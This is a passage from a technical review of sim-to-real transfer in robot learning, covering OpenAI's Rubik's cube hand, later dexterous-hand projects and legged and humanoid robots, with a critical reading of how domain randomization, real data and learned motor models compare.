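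OpenAI also observed that the hand sometimes turned the wrong face by accident. It usually turned that face back and then carried on with the original step, although nobody had changed its instructions. This is evidence about which goal the policy pursued. As with the block, training with random targets had penalised policies that ignored them. The targets varied because of how the program set them, not because of ADR, which varied the physics.

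### Learning during a trial

OpenAI argues that ADR leads to *meta-learning*, meaning that the policy learns about the current physics while it acts. It reasons that a network of limited size cannot memorise a solution for every simulation in an ever-wider range, and that no single compromise works in all of them, so the network would have to infer the physics as it goes.

To test this, the researchers ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand only had to flip the cube, 50 times in a row. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later ones took about 4 seconds. These averages include only trials that reached 50 flips. Otherwise, trials in difficult simulations would have dropped out early, and even a policy that learned nothing would have seemed to speed up.

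The first flip might also be slow because the cube starts in an awkward position. The researchers therefore changed one thing at a time after the 10th and 30th flips.

The researchers reset the LSTM's internal state without changing the cube or the physics. The next flip was slower, and speed then recovered. The slowdown was much smaller than at the start of a trial, so the starting position probably explains part of the initial delay. The rest must come from the lack of memory, since the reset changed nothing else. But the memory could contain information other than the physics, such as a smoothed estimate of where the cube is.

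**Changing the physics.** In this test, the program resampled all the physical parameters but kept the policy's memory. Flips slowed down and then recovered, but the hand also failed more often than after a memory wipe. OpenAI attributes the failures to the policy still acting on what it had learned about the old physics. A sudden drop in friction might also loosen the hand's grip, whatever the memory contains. Wiping the memory at the same moment would help separate these explanations, but OpenAI reports no such test. The recovery is better evidence of adaptation than the failures are, because the new physics came from the same ranges as the old and stayed fixed while the flips got faster.

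The researchers also locked one of the hand's joints at random, a fault that ADR did not vary. When the joint was locked from the start, the hand improved throughout the 50 flips but never did as well as an intact hand. When it locked partway through, failures jumped and then became less frequent, but the hand never quite did as well as one with a joint locked from the start. The researchers suggest that the policy's memory may become less flexible once it has settled, or that the policy had less time to adjust.

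These tests are much stronger evidence than Dactyl's because they change the memory and the physics separately, but they all took place in simulation. OpenAI says the policy was more likely to fail in the first few steps on the real hand, as one would expect if it needed time to adapt. The reported trials give mixed support for this claim. With the cameras reading the faces, five trials ended after 3 or 4 successes and the other five reached at least 17. With the Giiker cube, only one trial in ten ended before the 13th success.

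### What the memory contains

The researchers also trained small networks to predict physical parameters from the LSTM's internal state, as they had done for the size of Dactyl's block. Each network predicted whether a parameter was above or below its average. At the start of an attempt, the predictions were no better than chance. After a few seconds, they were right more than 80% of the time for the cube's size, but only 50 to 60% of the time for its mass.

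The cube's mass varied more than fourfold in these tests, from 36 to 158 grams, while its size varied by only about 15% in either direction. The cube policy's memory still contained more information about size than about mass, and OpenAI suggests this is because size matters more for turning a face. The block policy's memory contained more information about mass. OpenAI points out that this policy tosses the block around, while the cube policy moves more carefully to keep the faces aligned.

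A second explanation is that mass is harder to detect. The policy receives the positions of the fingertips and the cube but no force measurements, so it can infer mass only from how the cube moves, whereas size directly affects where the fingers meet the cube. Under either explanation, the policy may adapt to the cube's size but merely tolerate its mass, even though ADR varied both in the same way.

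The results for the four block policies tested this way support OpenAI's view that varied training encourages inference. After 4.8 seconds, a network could classify the block's size correctly 68% of the time for the small ADR policy and 83% for the XL policy, though the XL policy had also trained much longer.

As with Dactyl, these results don't show that the policy uses the information about size. Wiping the memory did affect the hand's movements, but it removed everything stored there, so the effect can't be attributed specifically to losing the size information.

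### Gloves, blankets and tied fingers

In its best-known demonstrations, OpenAI disturbed the real hand while it worked on the cube. The researchers put a rubber glove on the hand, strapped fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a stuffed giraffe. The policy had not trained with any of these disturbances, but it still completed several flips and rotations under each.

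The researchers did not count successes in these tests, so the effect of each disturbance on performance is unknown. The paper reports "multiple" flips and rotations, while the announcement says that the hand could perform "most" of them, though not as well as usual. MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube* reported that the hand had solved the cube under such conditions, but the paper doesn't support that.

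The disturbances also test different parts of the system. The blanket mainly hides the cube from the cameras, so it tests the vision network and how well the policy handles poor estimates. The glove changes friction, which ADR had varied, but also the shape and softness of the fingers. Strapping fingers together restricts the hand somewhat like a locked joint. The policy may have inferred what had changed, or it may just have kept correcting its errors, as Peng's arm could have done with the packet of chips under the puck. Without a comparison with a policy that had no memory, or one trained on narrower ranges, the demonstrations don't show which of these happened or whether ADR was responsible.

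### The dispute over "solving"

OpenAI announced the work in October 2019 with a polished video. Liang and Kurenkov note in *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand* that several news outlets published articles the same day because OpenAI had told journalists before it told most other researchers. The Washington Post's headline said the hand had learned to solve the cube on its own, "just like a human". The newspaper later published a correction explaining that the research was about handling the cube, not solving the puzzle.

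The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus blamed OpenAI for much of the confusion. In *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation*, published in The Gradient, he argued that the announcement and video led many people to think the network had learned which faces to turn, when a conventional algorithm from 1992 chose the turns. He added that viewers could easily miss the Bluetooth sensors and the 20% success rate. *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* (Wiltz, 2019) reports that Marcus called the work impressive but wanted a title about manipulating the cube rather than solving it.

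The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed* reports that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the criticism "bad faith". Marcus replied that it was a matter of facts. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University found the research interesting but objected to presenting it mainly through "weapons-grade press releases".

OpenAI's announcement names the algorithm, Kociemba's solver, in its main text and gives both success rates near the beginning, but it does not mention that those rates came from the cube with sensors. In the sharpest exchange, Marcus wrote that the success rate for a full scramble was zero without sensors, and Wojciech Zaremba, OpenAI's head of robotics, answered, "Not true Gary." Zaremba also acknowledged that results without sensors were weaker and blamed the limits of the vision system.

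OpenAI's table supports Marcus, since the hand completed no full scrambles in ten trials when cameras read the faces. But ten failures do not prove that the true rate is zero. In those trials, the hand failed about once in 14 steps. At that rate, it would complete a full scramble about once in 25 trials, so Zaremba may have known of a successful run. Wiltz reports no figures from him that would show whether he did.

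Roboticists also disagreed about whether the method would lead to general-purpose robots. Marcin Andrychowicz of OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that few rigid objects are more complicated than a Rubik's cube, and that the same approach could train robots for tasks with several objects or soft ones. Dmitry Berenson of the University of Michigan replied that each new task had required "a huge amount of engineering". The details of the project largely support his point. With ADR, the researchers did not have to set ranges by hand, but they still had to build a simulated cube, round its edges, correct the model of the tendons and modify a real cube so they could read its faces.

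Leslie Kaelbling of MIT objected that the hand learned each skill largely from scratch, whereas a competent person who learns to whip something with a spoon does not have to relearn how to move. OpenAI later disbanded its robotics team. Zaremba said a lack of data had been holding the work back, according to *Bye Bye Bots*.

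## Robot hands since 2022

OpenAI's robot hand depended on equipment that few laboratories could afford. In *DeXtreme*, Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022) repeated the block task at NVIDIA with a hand that costs about a tenth as much, three ordinary cameras and eight graphics processors. Later projects had robot hands handle pens, screws and tools, and in several of them, policies trained in randomized simulation did badly until the researchers added data from the real hand.

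### The same recipe on a cheaper hand

DeXtreme uses the Allegro Hand, which has four fingers and 16 motor-driven joints. Its trials followed the same rules as OpenAI's, except that they did not stop at 50 successes.

Handa and colleagues kept OpenAI's LSTM, ADR, the critic that receives the true simulated state, and the random network that interferes with the motors. They switched to Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs on GPUs, and simulated 16,384 hands on each of eight GPUs. Their best policy trained for two and a half days, while OpenAI's best had taken months.

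DeXtreme's policy receives joint angles instead of the fingertip positions that OpenAI's control network received from motion-capture markers. A vision network estimates where the block is. This estimate sometimes jumped when the fingers hid the block. To prepare the policy for such jumps, the program replaced the estimate with a random one at up to 30% of the steps in a simulated attempt.

The control policy trained without real data, but the vision network used some indirectly. The researchers noted block positions on the real hand where the network's estimate was unreliable, recreated them in simulation and rendered more images around them with varied lighting.

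ADR widened some ranges a great deal. For example, the range for the block's friction grew from 0.3–0.9 times its default to 0.01–1.6 times. Mass and size stayed within fixed ranges because the simulator could not change them during a run.

### Real counts beside simulated ones

The researchers tested a policy with hand-set ranges and their best ADR policy on three days, running ten trials per policy each day. The table shows average successes per trial.

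| Ranges | In simulation | On the real hand, by day | Best real trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | about 35 | 14.8, 11.9, 10.0 | 35 |
| ADR | 38 | 27.8, 26.6, 20.8 | 112 |

Over all 30 trials, the hand-set policy failed about once in 13 attempted rotations and the ADR policy about once in 26, but the ADR policy had also trained for nearly twice as long. It averaged 25 successful rotations per trial on the real hand, well short of the 38 in simulation, and single trials ranged from 1 to 112.

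A block that swings past the target can count as a success. In a stricter test, the hand had to keep the block within 0.4 radians of the target for ten control steps in a row, about a third of a second. The ADR policy averaged 33 successes on this test in simulation and about 19 on the real hand.

Handa and colleagues also noticed that policies trained with identical ranges but different random seeds could behave quite differently on the real hand. They suspect that many policies do equally well in simulation and differ only in reality. They did not test this carefully, but the variation between seeds weakens the comparison in the table, since a lucky seed could account for part of ADR's advantage. It also suggests that simulated scores are of limited use for choosing between policies.

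Grip tape left on the palm from another project stopped the block from sliding, so the researchers peeled it off. They put up with other faults, such as a wire in the thumb that was loose during most of the trials, and the policy still worked surprisingly well.

### Spinning a pen

A block can rest on the palm between movements, but a pen passed between the fingers has no such support, so the hand can drop it if one finger moves late. In *Lessons from Learning to Spin "Pens"*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained an Allegro Hand to spin pen-like objects, using simulated cylinders and randomizing both their physical properties and the sensor readings.

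An *oracle*, a teacher policy that received a pen's exact shape, position, mass and friction from the simulator, first learned to spin the pen. A student policy, limited to inputs that real sensors could supply, then learned to copy the oracle while practising in simulation. With vision as input, the student did reasonably well in simulation, but on the real hand it usually turned the pen by 90 degrees and then dropped it. With joint readings alone, it failed even in simulation.

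In another approach, the researchers recorded the oracle's simulated attempts and trained a network to imitate them from joint readings. To collect real data, they replayed the commands from 15 long simulated attempts on the real hand without feedback. If a replay turned the object by more than a full circle, they kept the recording of the real hand. They stopped at 45 recordings, 15 for each of three objects, and trained the network further on those.

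A real trial succeeded if the object turned at least 180 degrees. These are averages over ten objects, seven of them absent from the real recordings:

| Control method | Real success |
|---|---|
| Vision policy straight from simulation | 3% |
| Imitation of simulated recordings only | 24% |
| Imitation of real recordings only | 32% |
| Replay of simulated commands, no feedback | 47% |
| Simulated recordings, then real ones | 65% |

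Surprisingly, blind replay did better than a network that reacts to its joint readings. Replay had an advantage because each trial started from a position that matched the recording. But the result also suggests that the oracle's movements were often good enough for the real hand, and that the network's reactions were the weak part. The network was trained on simulated joint readings, which may have differed enough from the real ones to cause errors. It was also trained only on the oracle's attempts, never on its own mistakes, so some of its errors may come from the imitation rather than the physics.

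When the researchers started from random grasps with three of the objects, replay succeeded in 34 to 54% of trials and the fully trained network succeeded in 74 to 82%. Seventy-five real recordings were not enough to replace the simulated ones. A network trained only on those real recordings had a success rate of 15 to 27% on three unfamiliar objects, though its design was also different.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the gap in physics "cannot be bridged by extensive domain randomization alone". Their experiments support a narrower conclusion, that the ranges they used were not enough and that 45 real recordings made up much of the difference. They compared training methods but published no comparison of wider or narrower ranges.

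### Measuring joints in a box of balls

Researchers can also use real data to model the robot. *DexNDM* (Liu, Wang and Yi, 2025) trained a policy to rotate many kinds of object in simulations with randomized physical properties, then learned how the joints of a real LEAP hand respond to commands.

Collecting such data while the hand holds an object is slow, because the hand keeps dropping it and someone has to put it back. Liu and colleagues instead placed the hand in a box of soft balls and replayed the simulated policy's commands, adding noise to some of them. The balls pushed back on the fingers in constantly changing ways. The hand had no object to drop, so it could collect data unattended.

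From these recordings they trained a separate model for each joint i. It predicts the joint's next position q from that joint's own recent positions and commands a:

$$q^{i}_{t+1} = f_i\big(q^{i}_{t-W+1:t},\; a^{i}_{t-W+1:t}\big)$$

W is the number of recent steps. Another network then learns to adjust the original policy's commands so that, according to these models, each real joint ends up where the simulated joint did. For example, if a loaded finger moves only three quarters as far as the simulated one, the network can command a larger movement. This method measures the motor's response and compensates for it, whereas randomization would prepare the policy for many possible responses.

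The table shows how far the hand turned objects about the vertical axis with its palm facing down, in radians (a full circle is about 6.3).

| Objects | No correction | One model of the whole hand | One model per joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular shapes | 11.7 | 7.4 | 23.8 |
| Small | 6.9 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| Irregular shapes | 5.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 |

The simulated policy was already useful without correction, and adding a separate model of each joint improved it, roughly doubling the rotation for regular shapes. A single model of the whole hand made the policy worse. Its data came from fingers moving among loose balls, where they rarely take the combination of positions needed to hold an object, so the model had to predict situations unlike its data. The joint models had less of this problem because a single joint under load behaves much the same in either setting.

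Rotation of small objects about the other axes improved by only about a tenth, which is comparable to the spread between repeated tests. Liu and colleagues trained two correction methods from work on arms and legged robots on data from an empty hand, and with either method the hand could not turn even a cylinder.

The joint models don't represent the object. They capture the load on a finger but not whether the object is slipping, and Liu and colleagues regard this incomplete information as the method's main limitation.

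### Threads and fingertip forces

As a nut is tightened, the thread draws it down, but most simulators leave this effect out. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations* (Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated nuts and screwdriver handles that turn on a simple hinge and never move downward. The training varied the objects' mass, balance, friction and size, as well as the motor controller's settings, but varying these cannot reproduce the effect of a thread.

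On the real hand, the policy could turn a nut but not drive it down, because the arm did not move. With a screwdriver, it completed 42% of the required rotation on average and never finished in ten trials. The researchers then had a person steer the wrist while the policy ran the fingers, and recorded 72 sessions of two to three minutes each. A new policy trained on these recordings, with touch readings and a short history of observations, reached 95%.

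Touch explains only part of this improvement, since a policy trained on the same recordings without touch or history reached 69%. That policy could also move the wrist, unlike the original, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of real physics either. In *DexPort* (2026), a simulation-trained skill similarly turns the screwdriver while a person guides the wrist.

A person can also correct individual fingers. In *ReDex*, Li, Tabatabaee and colleagues (2026) trained policies to flip an object in the hand and to rotate a screwdriver, randomizing the object's physics, the controller's settings, and the noise in sensors and commands. The policies had memory and learned to infer the physics from recent joint movements. Even so, they flipped a block or a phone in only 7 of 50 real trials and completed 26% of a full turn with three screwdrivers. The fingers mostly moved in a sensible order,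 but they let go at the wrong moment or pressed too lightly.

The researchers made the failing fingers soft enough to push by hand while the policy continued to control the others. Sensors in the fingertips recorded the forces. This matters because the hand takes positions as commands. To press on an object, it has to aim for a point slightly inside the surface, and a recording of where the finger actually was would lose that pressure. Li and colleagues therefore shifted each recorded position q according to the measured force f:

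$$a = q + K^{-1}J^{\top}f$$

The matrix J relates joint movements to fingertip movements, so its transpose turns the force into joint torques. K is a chosen stiffness that turns those torques into a small extra movement.

New policies trained on the corrected recordings flipped the objects in 43 of 50 trials and completed 95% of the turn. The corrections for the block took 2.4 minutes of guiding the thumb across 30 recordings. In a smaller test, a policy that learned only the corrected movements succeeded in 4 of 10 flips. The full method, which also used the forces and smoothed the start and end of each correction, succeeded in 9 of 10.

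Li and colleagues also tried keeping the simulated policy and adding a learned correction to its commands, using the same recordings. Two versions flipped the block in 3 and 1 of 25 trials, no better than the uncorrected policy's 4. Liu's correction had worked, but it used thousands of recordings made automatically. Li's main approach requires a separate policy for every object, and these policies may have lost some of the simulated policy's ability to handle unfamiliar conditions.

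### Contact, touch and motors

In most of this work, the same three things are difficult to simulate: how objects slide and press against fingers, touch sensor readings, and how motors respond under load. *LAMP* (2026) attributes the reality gap in dexterous hands to abrupt changes in contact, fine-scale friction and soft materials, so it does its reinforcement learning on the real hand.

Researchers have mostly left touch out of simulation. OpenAI disconnected its touch sensors, and Hsieh's and Li's groups added touch only once they had real recordings. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) is an exception that combines simulated touch with a calibration relating motor current to torque, and randomizes the motor properties that remain uncertain. Its policies grasp with controlled force and rotate objects on a real hand without further training.

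Better sensors can make motors easier to deal with. In *Learning Robust Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation from Joint Sensors with Proprioceptive Transformer* (2026), a tendon-driven hand rotated a cube at 11.8 turns a minute when the policy used sensors in the joints. The speed was 9.3 turns a minute when the policy used joint angles estimated from the motors, because stretch and slack in the tendons distort those estimates.

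Wider ranges might close these gaps, but this is largely untested. Of these projects, only DeXtreme compares different ranges on a real hand in its main results, and there ADR narrowed the gap but did not close it. The pen, joint-model and finger-correction studies each use one set of ranges and then add real data. They show that a little real data can be very effective, but a policy trained on broader ranges might have needed less of it. The answer is clearer for the screw thread, which no range of hinge settings can reproduce.

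### Transfer without real robot data

Other recent systems don't need this repair. *SimToolReal* (Kedia, Lum and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy for an arm and hand to pick up simulated tools and move them through random positions and orientations. Each tool had a handle and a head of random shape, size and density. The simulation also varied delays, added errors to the tool's estimated position, and pushed and twisted the tool at random. The policy, like OpenAI's, has an LSTM.

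On the real robot, cameras track the tool, and the sequence of target positions comes from a video of a person using it. The policy handled hammers, brushes, markers and other tools in 120 real trials covering 24 tasks, with no training on those objects. On average, it got 37% further through the tasks than methods that copy human hand movements or keep a fixed grasp.

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to two arms with two hands in *SimDuoReal*. They randomized the physics of the robot and objects, added sensor noise and applied random forces. In November 2026 they reported success in 61 of 80 real-world trials of barcode scanning, peg insertion, cleaning and cooking, with unfamiliar objects and no real-world training data. Haozhi Qi, one of the project's leaders, had also worked on the pen and the screwdriver, so the two approaches don't come from entirely separate groups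 of researchers.

Two other projects avoid real robot data or corrections. *DexFormer* (2026) argues for a single policy with memory, trained across widely varied hands and physics, instead of a learned model of the real robot. *Dexterous Robot Manipulation from Human Demonstrations via Contact-Anchored Retargeting* (2026) reports four two-handed tasks on real hardware with no robot data, but it starts from recordings of human hands and uses a simulator to compute the contact forces they lack.

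Feedback may partly explain these successes. Kedia's policy receives the tool's position 30 times a second and can correct a tool that has shifted in the grasp. The uncorrected policies in Hsieh's and Li's experiments had only joint readings, so they could drift off a screwdriver without any direct sign of it. Feedback can't fully explain the results, since the pen policy that used vision failed too. The tasks also differ in how easily the hand can recover from an error. A hand that has closed around a hammer can adjust its grip, but a hand spinning a pen has little time to do so.

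SimDuoReal managed peg insertion without real data, even though the task depends on close contact. In the real trials, however, a person in a virtual-reality headset moved a virtual copy of each object, and the policy made the real object follow. The operator could see a misaligned peg and shift the target, so some of the correction that other projects put into training may have come from the person during the task.

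## Walking robots: randomizing physics or measuring it

The robot-hand projects left open whether wider randomization ranges or better measurements would help more. Researchers working on walking robots have tested this more directly. They trained policies with and without motor measurements, and with and without randomized physics, and compared them on real robots.

### What a simulated leg can get wrong

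A walking policy usually doesn't set the motors' torque itself. It picks a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller converts the target into a torque τ:

$$\tau = k_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - k_d\,\dot q$$

Here q is the joint's angle and q̇ is its speed. The first term pulls the joint toward the target like a spring of stiffness k_p, and the second term resists movement.

A real motor may produce less torque than this formula specifies, or deliver it late. Sensor readings and commands take time to travel. A joint turning at 10 radians a second moves about 11 degrees in 20 milliseconds, so a policy acting on an old reading can push at the wrong moment. Ground friction limits how hard a foot can push sideways before it slips. An added load changes both the weight on the legs and the robot's balance. The review *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*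 (2024) adds that motors respond differently as they heat up, and that real feet are usually soft, although most simulators treat them as rigid.

### Measuring the motors

In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained a small four-legged robot called Minitaur to trot and gallop. In the standard simulator it learned only a slow walk, and the real robot fell immediately. The researchers took a Minitaur apart to measure and weigh its pieces, then corrected two errors in the simulation. The simulated motors' torque rose in proportion to the current, but a real motor's torque levels off at high currents. The simulator also had no delay, while on the real robot the policy acted on sensor readings 15 to 19 milliseconds old. After these corrections, the robot learned to gallop at 1.34 m/s in simulation and reached 1.18 m/s in reality.

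To test whether the corrections mattered, Tan and colleagues trained three groups of 100 trotting controllers, varying the settings and random seeds within each group. The first group trained in the standard simulator, the second in the standard simulator with random pushes, and the third in the corrected simulator with random pushes. They then picked the three controllers from each group that did best in simulation and ran each one three times on the robot. The first two groups did badly on the robot, while the third did about as well as in simulation. Controllers failed when the simulator left out either the motor correction or the delay.

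Randomizing the motor's strength would probably not have fixed the motor error. A random strength factor scales the torque by the same amount at every current, so it can't reproduce torque that levels off as the current rises. *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization* (2018) tested this with two simulated Minitaurs. The policy was trained on a simple motor model with 25 randomized parameters, and when it was run on a more accurate motor model, the robot tended to sink to the ground.

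Randomization did help the real Minitaur once the simulator was better. The best results came from combining randomization with a policy that received only four numbers, for the body's tilt and how fast it was changing. In all nine runs, the robot trotted more than three metres without falling. Adding the eight motor angles to the input raised scores in simulation but lowered them on the robot. OpenAI's robot hand similarly did better without its hard-to-simulate sensors.

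Minitaur's motors drive its legs directly, which makes them fairly easy to model. The larger ANYmal has a spring in each joint, and its motors have layers of control software. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, therefore trained a small neural network to predict each joint's torque. Its inputs were the joint's speed and its position error e, the gap between the actual and target angles, now and at two earlier moments:

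$$\tau_t = f\big(e_t,\, e_{t-0.01},\, e_{t-0.02},\, \dot q_t,\, \dot q_{t-0.01},\, \dot q_{t-0.02}\big)$$

The subscripts are in seconds. The robot has 12 identical motors, so less than four minutes of movement supplied over a million examples. On movements produced by the trained walking policies, the network's typical error was about 1 N·m, compared with 5.7 N·m for a model that assumes a perfect motor with no delay.

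The researchers then trained three otherwise identical walking policies, one with this network, one with the perfect motor and one with a conventional motor model that they had tuned for more than a week. The policy trained with the network followed changing speed commands on the real robot for five minutes without falling. With each of the other two, the robot's legs shook violently and it fell before completing a step. A separate policy, trained for speed with the learned motor model, reached 1.5 m/s, 25% above ANYmal's previous record.

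Hwangbo and colleagues also randomized the robot's body, varying the masses by up to 15% and the centres of mass and joint positions by up to 2 cm. Policies trained with poor motor models still failed. But the researchers don't report training any policy over a wide range of motor delays, so randomizing the motors might also have worked.

### Walking without randomized physics

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) asked whether a four-legged Laikago robot needed randomization. Peng and colleagues had earlier needed an extra adaptation step on the real robot to make a Laikago trot and pace. Xie and colleagues trained without randomized physics, and their policies trotted and paced on the real robot with no adaptation step. The trotting robot stayed up with an extra 10 kg on its back and with 16 milliseconds of added delay.

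They then changed two design choices to match the earlier project more closely. One set of policies no longer received the body's estimated velocity. Another used a joint stiffness k_p of 160 N·m per radian instead of 40. The table shows how much load, delay and sideways force the policies tolerated in simulation, averaged over three training runs, and whether they worked on the real robot.

| Policy | Load | Delay | Sideways push | Real robot |
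|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, original design | 20 kg | 17 ms | 43 N | Worked |
| Pace, no body velocity | 18 kg | 12 ms | 22 N | Failed |
| Pace, no body velocity, randomized | 9 kg | 38 ms | 13 N | Failed |
| Trot, original design | 9 kg | 17 ms | 50 N | Worked |
| Trot, stiff joints | 18 kg | 17 ms | 18 N | Failed |
| Trot, stiff joints, randomized | 8 kg | 41 ms | 12 N | Failed |

In pacing, the legs on one side of the body swing together. Without the body's velocity as an input, the policy couldn't control the robot's sideways movement, and the robot often fell. Random sideways pushes during training did not help. The policy also had no memory, so it couldn't work out the velocity from earlier readings, though a policy with memory might have.

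When a foot lands slightly early, stiff joints produce larger unwanted forces than soft ones. If the ground stops a joint 0.1 radians short of its target, the controller adds 4 N·m of torque at the lower stiffness but 16 N·m at the higher one. The stiff robot sometimes kicked a leg backward before the foot had reached the ground.

Xie and colleagues conclude that randomization was neither necessary nor sufficient in these settings. The finding that it was unnecessary depends on how well they already knew the robot. The manufacturer's figure for the body mass was typically within 5%, and the real delay was usually below 4 milliseconds. The policy also trained with random noise in its own actions, which gave it some practice recovering from disturbances. They tested only one policy per gait on the real robot, at moderate speeds, and they expect the reality gap to be larger for running and jumping.

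### The price of wide ranges

Randomization let Laikago's policies tolerate much longer delays, but the real robot had almost no delay. It also made them less tolerant of loads and pushes. When Xie and colleagues added randomization to the trotting policy that already worked, its top speed fell from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s, both in simulation and on the robot.

Tan and colleagues measured the same trade-off in simulation by testing Minitaur's controllers across the whole range of each parameter. Randomization made performance steadier but lowered the average.

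Ground friction shows why a policy becomes cautious. A robot can accelerate at no more than about μg before its feet slip, where μ is the friction coefficient. On a floor with μ = 0.8, that allows 7.8 m/s². Suppose training penalizes a fall much more than it rewards extra speed, and the policy can't detect how slippery the floor is. If training includes floors down to μ = 0.5, the policy has to keep its acceleration below 4.9 m/s² on every floor. If training goes down to μ = 0.05, the limit is 0.5 m/s², even on a floor with plenty of grip.

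Randomizing only what is uncertain has fewer drawbacks. Xie and colleagues trained one policy with random delays of up to 20 milliseconds and everything else fixed. It tolerated 32 milliseconds of delay in simulation and on the real robot, compared with 17 for the policy trained without randomization.

Designers still disagree about how much variation to allow. *Humanoid SRL* (2026), a project that gives a humanoid extra limbs, varies the delay from 0 to 20 milliseconds and motor strength by only 5% either way. HoST, a system that trains humanoids to stand up, varies the delay from 0 to 100 milliseconds, according to *Physical AI*. Their tasks differ, so both choices could be reasonable. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) warns that heavy randomization can do worse than mild randomization.

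### Inferring the physics while walking

A robot that can tell a slippery floor from a rough one doesn't have to walk as if every floor were slippery. In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained the A1, a 12 kg four-legged robot, to infer such differences within a fraction of a second. The training had two stages, both in simulation.

In the first stage, the policy had access to the truth. The simulator supplied 17 numbers e, covering the load and its position, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the ground. An encoder network compressed these into a summary z of eight numbers. The policy π received z along with the robot's current state x and its previous action:

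$$z_t = \text{enc}(e_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t,\, a_{t-1},\, z_t)$$

Trial and error trained the encoder and the policy together, so z came to hold whatever helped the policy walk.

A real robot doesn't know e. In the second stage, an adaptation network φ therefore learned to estimate z from the last half second of states and actions:

$$\hat z_t = \phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\, a_{t-50:t-1})$$

The simulator could still compute the true z, so the researchers trained φ to minimise the squared error between its estimate and the true value. During this training, the robot walked using φ's own estimates, which were poor at first, so φ also learned from the stumbles its mistakes caused. It would not have seen these if it had trained only on smooth walking with the true z. On the real robot, φ updated its estimate 10 times a second while the policy acted 100 times a second.

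The researchers compared several approaches in simulation. They used slightly wider ranges than in training and changed the physics about once a second.

| Policy | Success | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized, no estimate of the physics | 62% | 1.13 m |
| Estimates the 17 parameters themselves | 57% | 1.17 m |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 74% | 1.34 m |
| Receives the true summary | 76% | 1.35 m |

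Adaptation closed about four-fifths of the gap between the randomized policy and the one that received the true summary. Estimating the 17 parameters themselves worked less well, perhaps partly because different causes can have the same effect. If extra weight and weak motors make a leg sag in the same way, half a second of movement may not be enough to distinguish them, but the robot may need the same correction for both.

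Kumar and colleagues also tried a single network that received the whole history directly, as memory-based policies for robot arms and hands do. It produced unnatural gaits and did poorly in simulation. It would also have made only 10 decisions a second on the robot's small computer.

On real ground, the robot walked through sand and mud without a failure and succeeded in 70% of trials on outdoor stairs, although it had trained on neither stairs nor soft ground. It carried up to 12 kg, twice the heaviest load in training. Since z only has to lead to the right action, mud might produce the same estimate as some combination of load and friction that the policy had trained on, but the researchers didn't test this explanation. The robot also succeeded in 90% of runs across an oily plastic sheet. Two of the numbers in z changed when its feet began to slip and stayed changed while it crossed.

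When the researchers switched off the adaptation network, the robot mostly stayed upright under heavy loads but didn't move forward. This comparison probably exaggerates the network's benefit, because the policy had learned to rely on an estimate it no longer received. In simulation, this policy succeeded 52% of the time with the network off, compared with 62% for the policy trained without an estimate. Kumar and colleagues did not test the policy trained without an estimate on real ground, to avoid damaging the robot.

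### Humanoids that learn from their own errors

Humanoids with two legs and a high centre of mass have even less room for error, particularly when they jump. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to copy athletic movements from videos of people. Their first policies, trained with basic randomization, could follow the movements on the real robot, but not well. The researchers recorded these attempts and replayed the same commands in the simulator, where the robot's movement differed significantly from the recorded one. They then trained a network Δ to adjust the simulated commands until the simulated movement matched the real one:

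$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\; a_t + \Delta(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

Here s is the robot's state and f_sim is the simulator. For example, if the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, Δ learns to weaken the commands. The policy then trains further in this corrected simulator and learns to cope with weak motors. The real robot runs the new policy without Δ. The correction for the LEAP hand instead adjusted the commands sent to the real hand.

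During data collection, the motors overheated and two G1 robots broke. Correcting all 23 joints would have needed more than 400 recordings, so Gao and colleagues used 100 to correct only the four ankle joints, whose linkage is difficult to simulate. The average position error fell from 61 to 50 mm for a kick, and from 159 to 112 mm for a basketball player's celebration that was not in the correction's training data.

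They compared alternatives by moving policies from one simulator to another. For the hardest movements, the error was 175 mm with no adjustment, 186 mm after fitting a few chosen parameters (including the body's mass and balance), and 129 mm with the learned correction. Measurement can therefore fail when the difference comes from something other than the fitted parameters.

Training with random noise in the commands helped, but less than the correction. Gao and colleagues report an error of 126 mm with the correction; for the noise, they give 150 mm in their text and 173 mm in a caption. They found that the mismatch was largest in the ankles and knees and differed between left and right, a pattern that uniform noise can't reproduce. As they write the formula, however, the noise is never negative, so it pushes every joint in one direction. Noise in both directions might have worked better.

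In *FADA*, Xie, Sobanbabu and colleagues (2026) call randomization standard for humanoids but say it often produces cautious policies. Their method splits the policy in two. A planner predicts what the joint and balance sensors should read over the next few moments, and a second network chooses the commands to produce those readings. After about two minutes of movement on the real robot, they retrain only the second network. They don't need a reward or good demonstrations, because the network can learn even from a clumsy movement which commands produced it.

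After this retraining, a G1 could follow a line accurately on a slope, and another humanoid, the Booster T1, could pull a 6 kg laundry basket over a finish line. Neither robot had managed its task with simulation training alone. Rapid Motor Adaptation also responds to real movement, but it interprets that movement with a network trained only in simulation. Retraining on real data can correct errors in that interpretation.

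Other humanoid tasks don't require real data. *AdaptManip* (2026) trained a G1 to lift and deliver boxes, varying the robot's mass, the motor controller's settings and the size, weight and friction of the box. The policy ran on the real robot without further tuning.

### Measuring the robot and varying its surroundings

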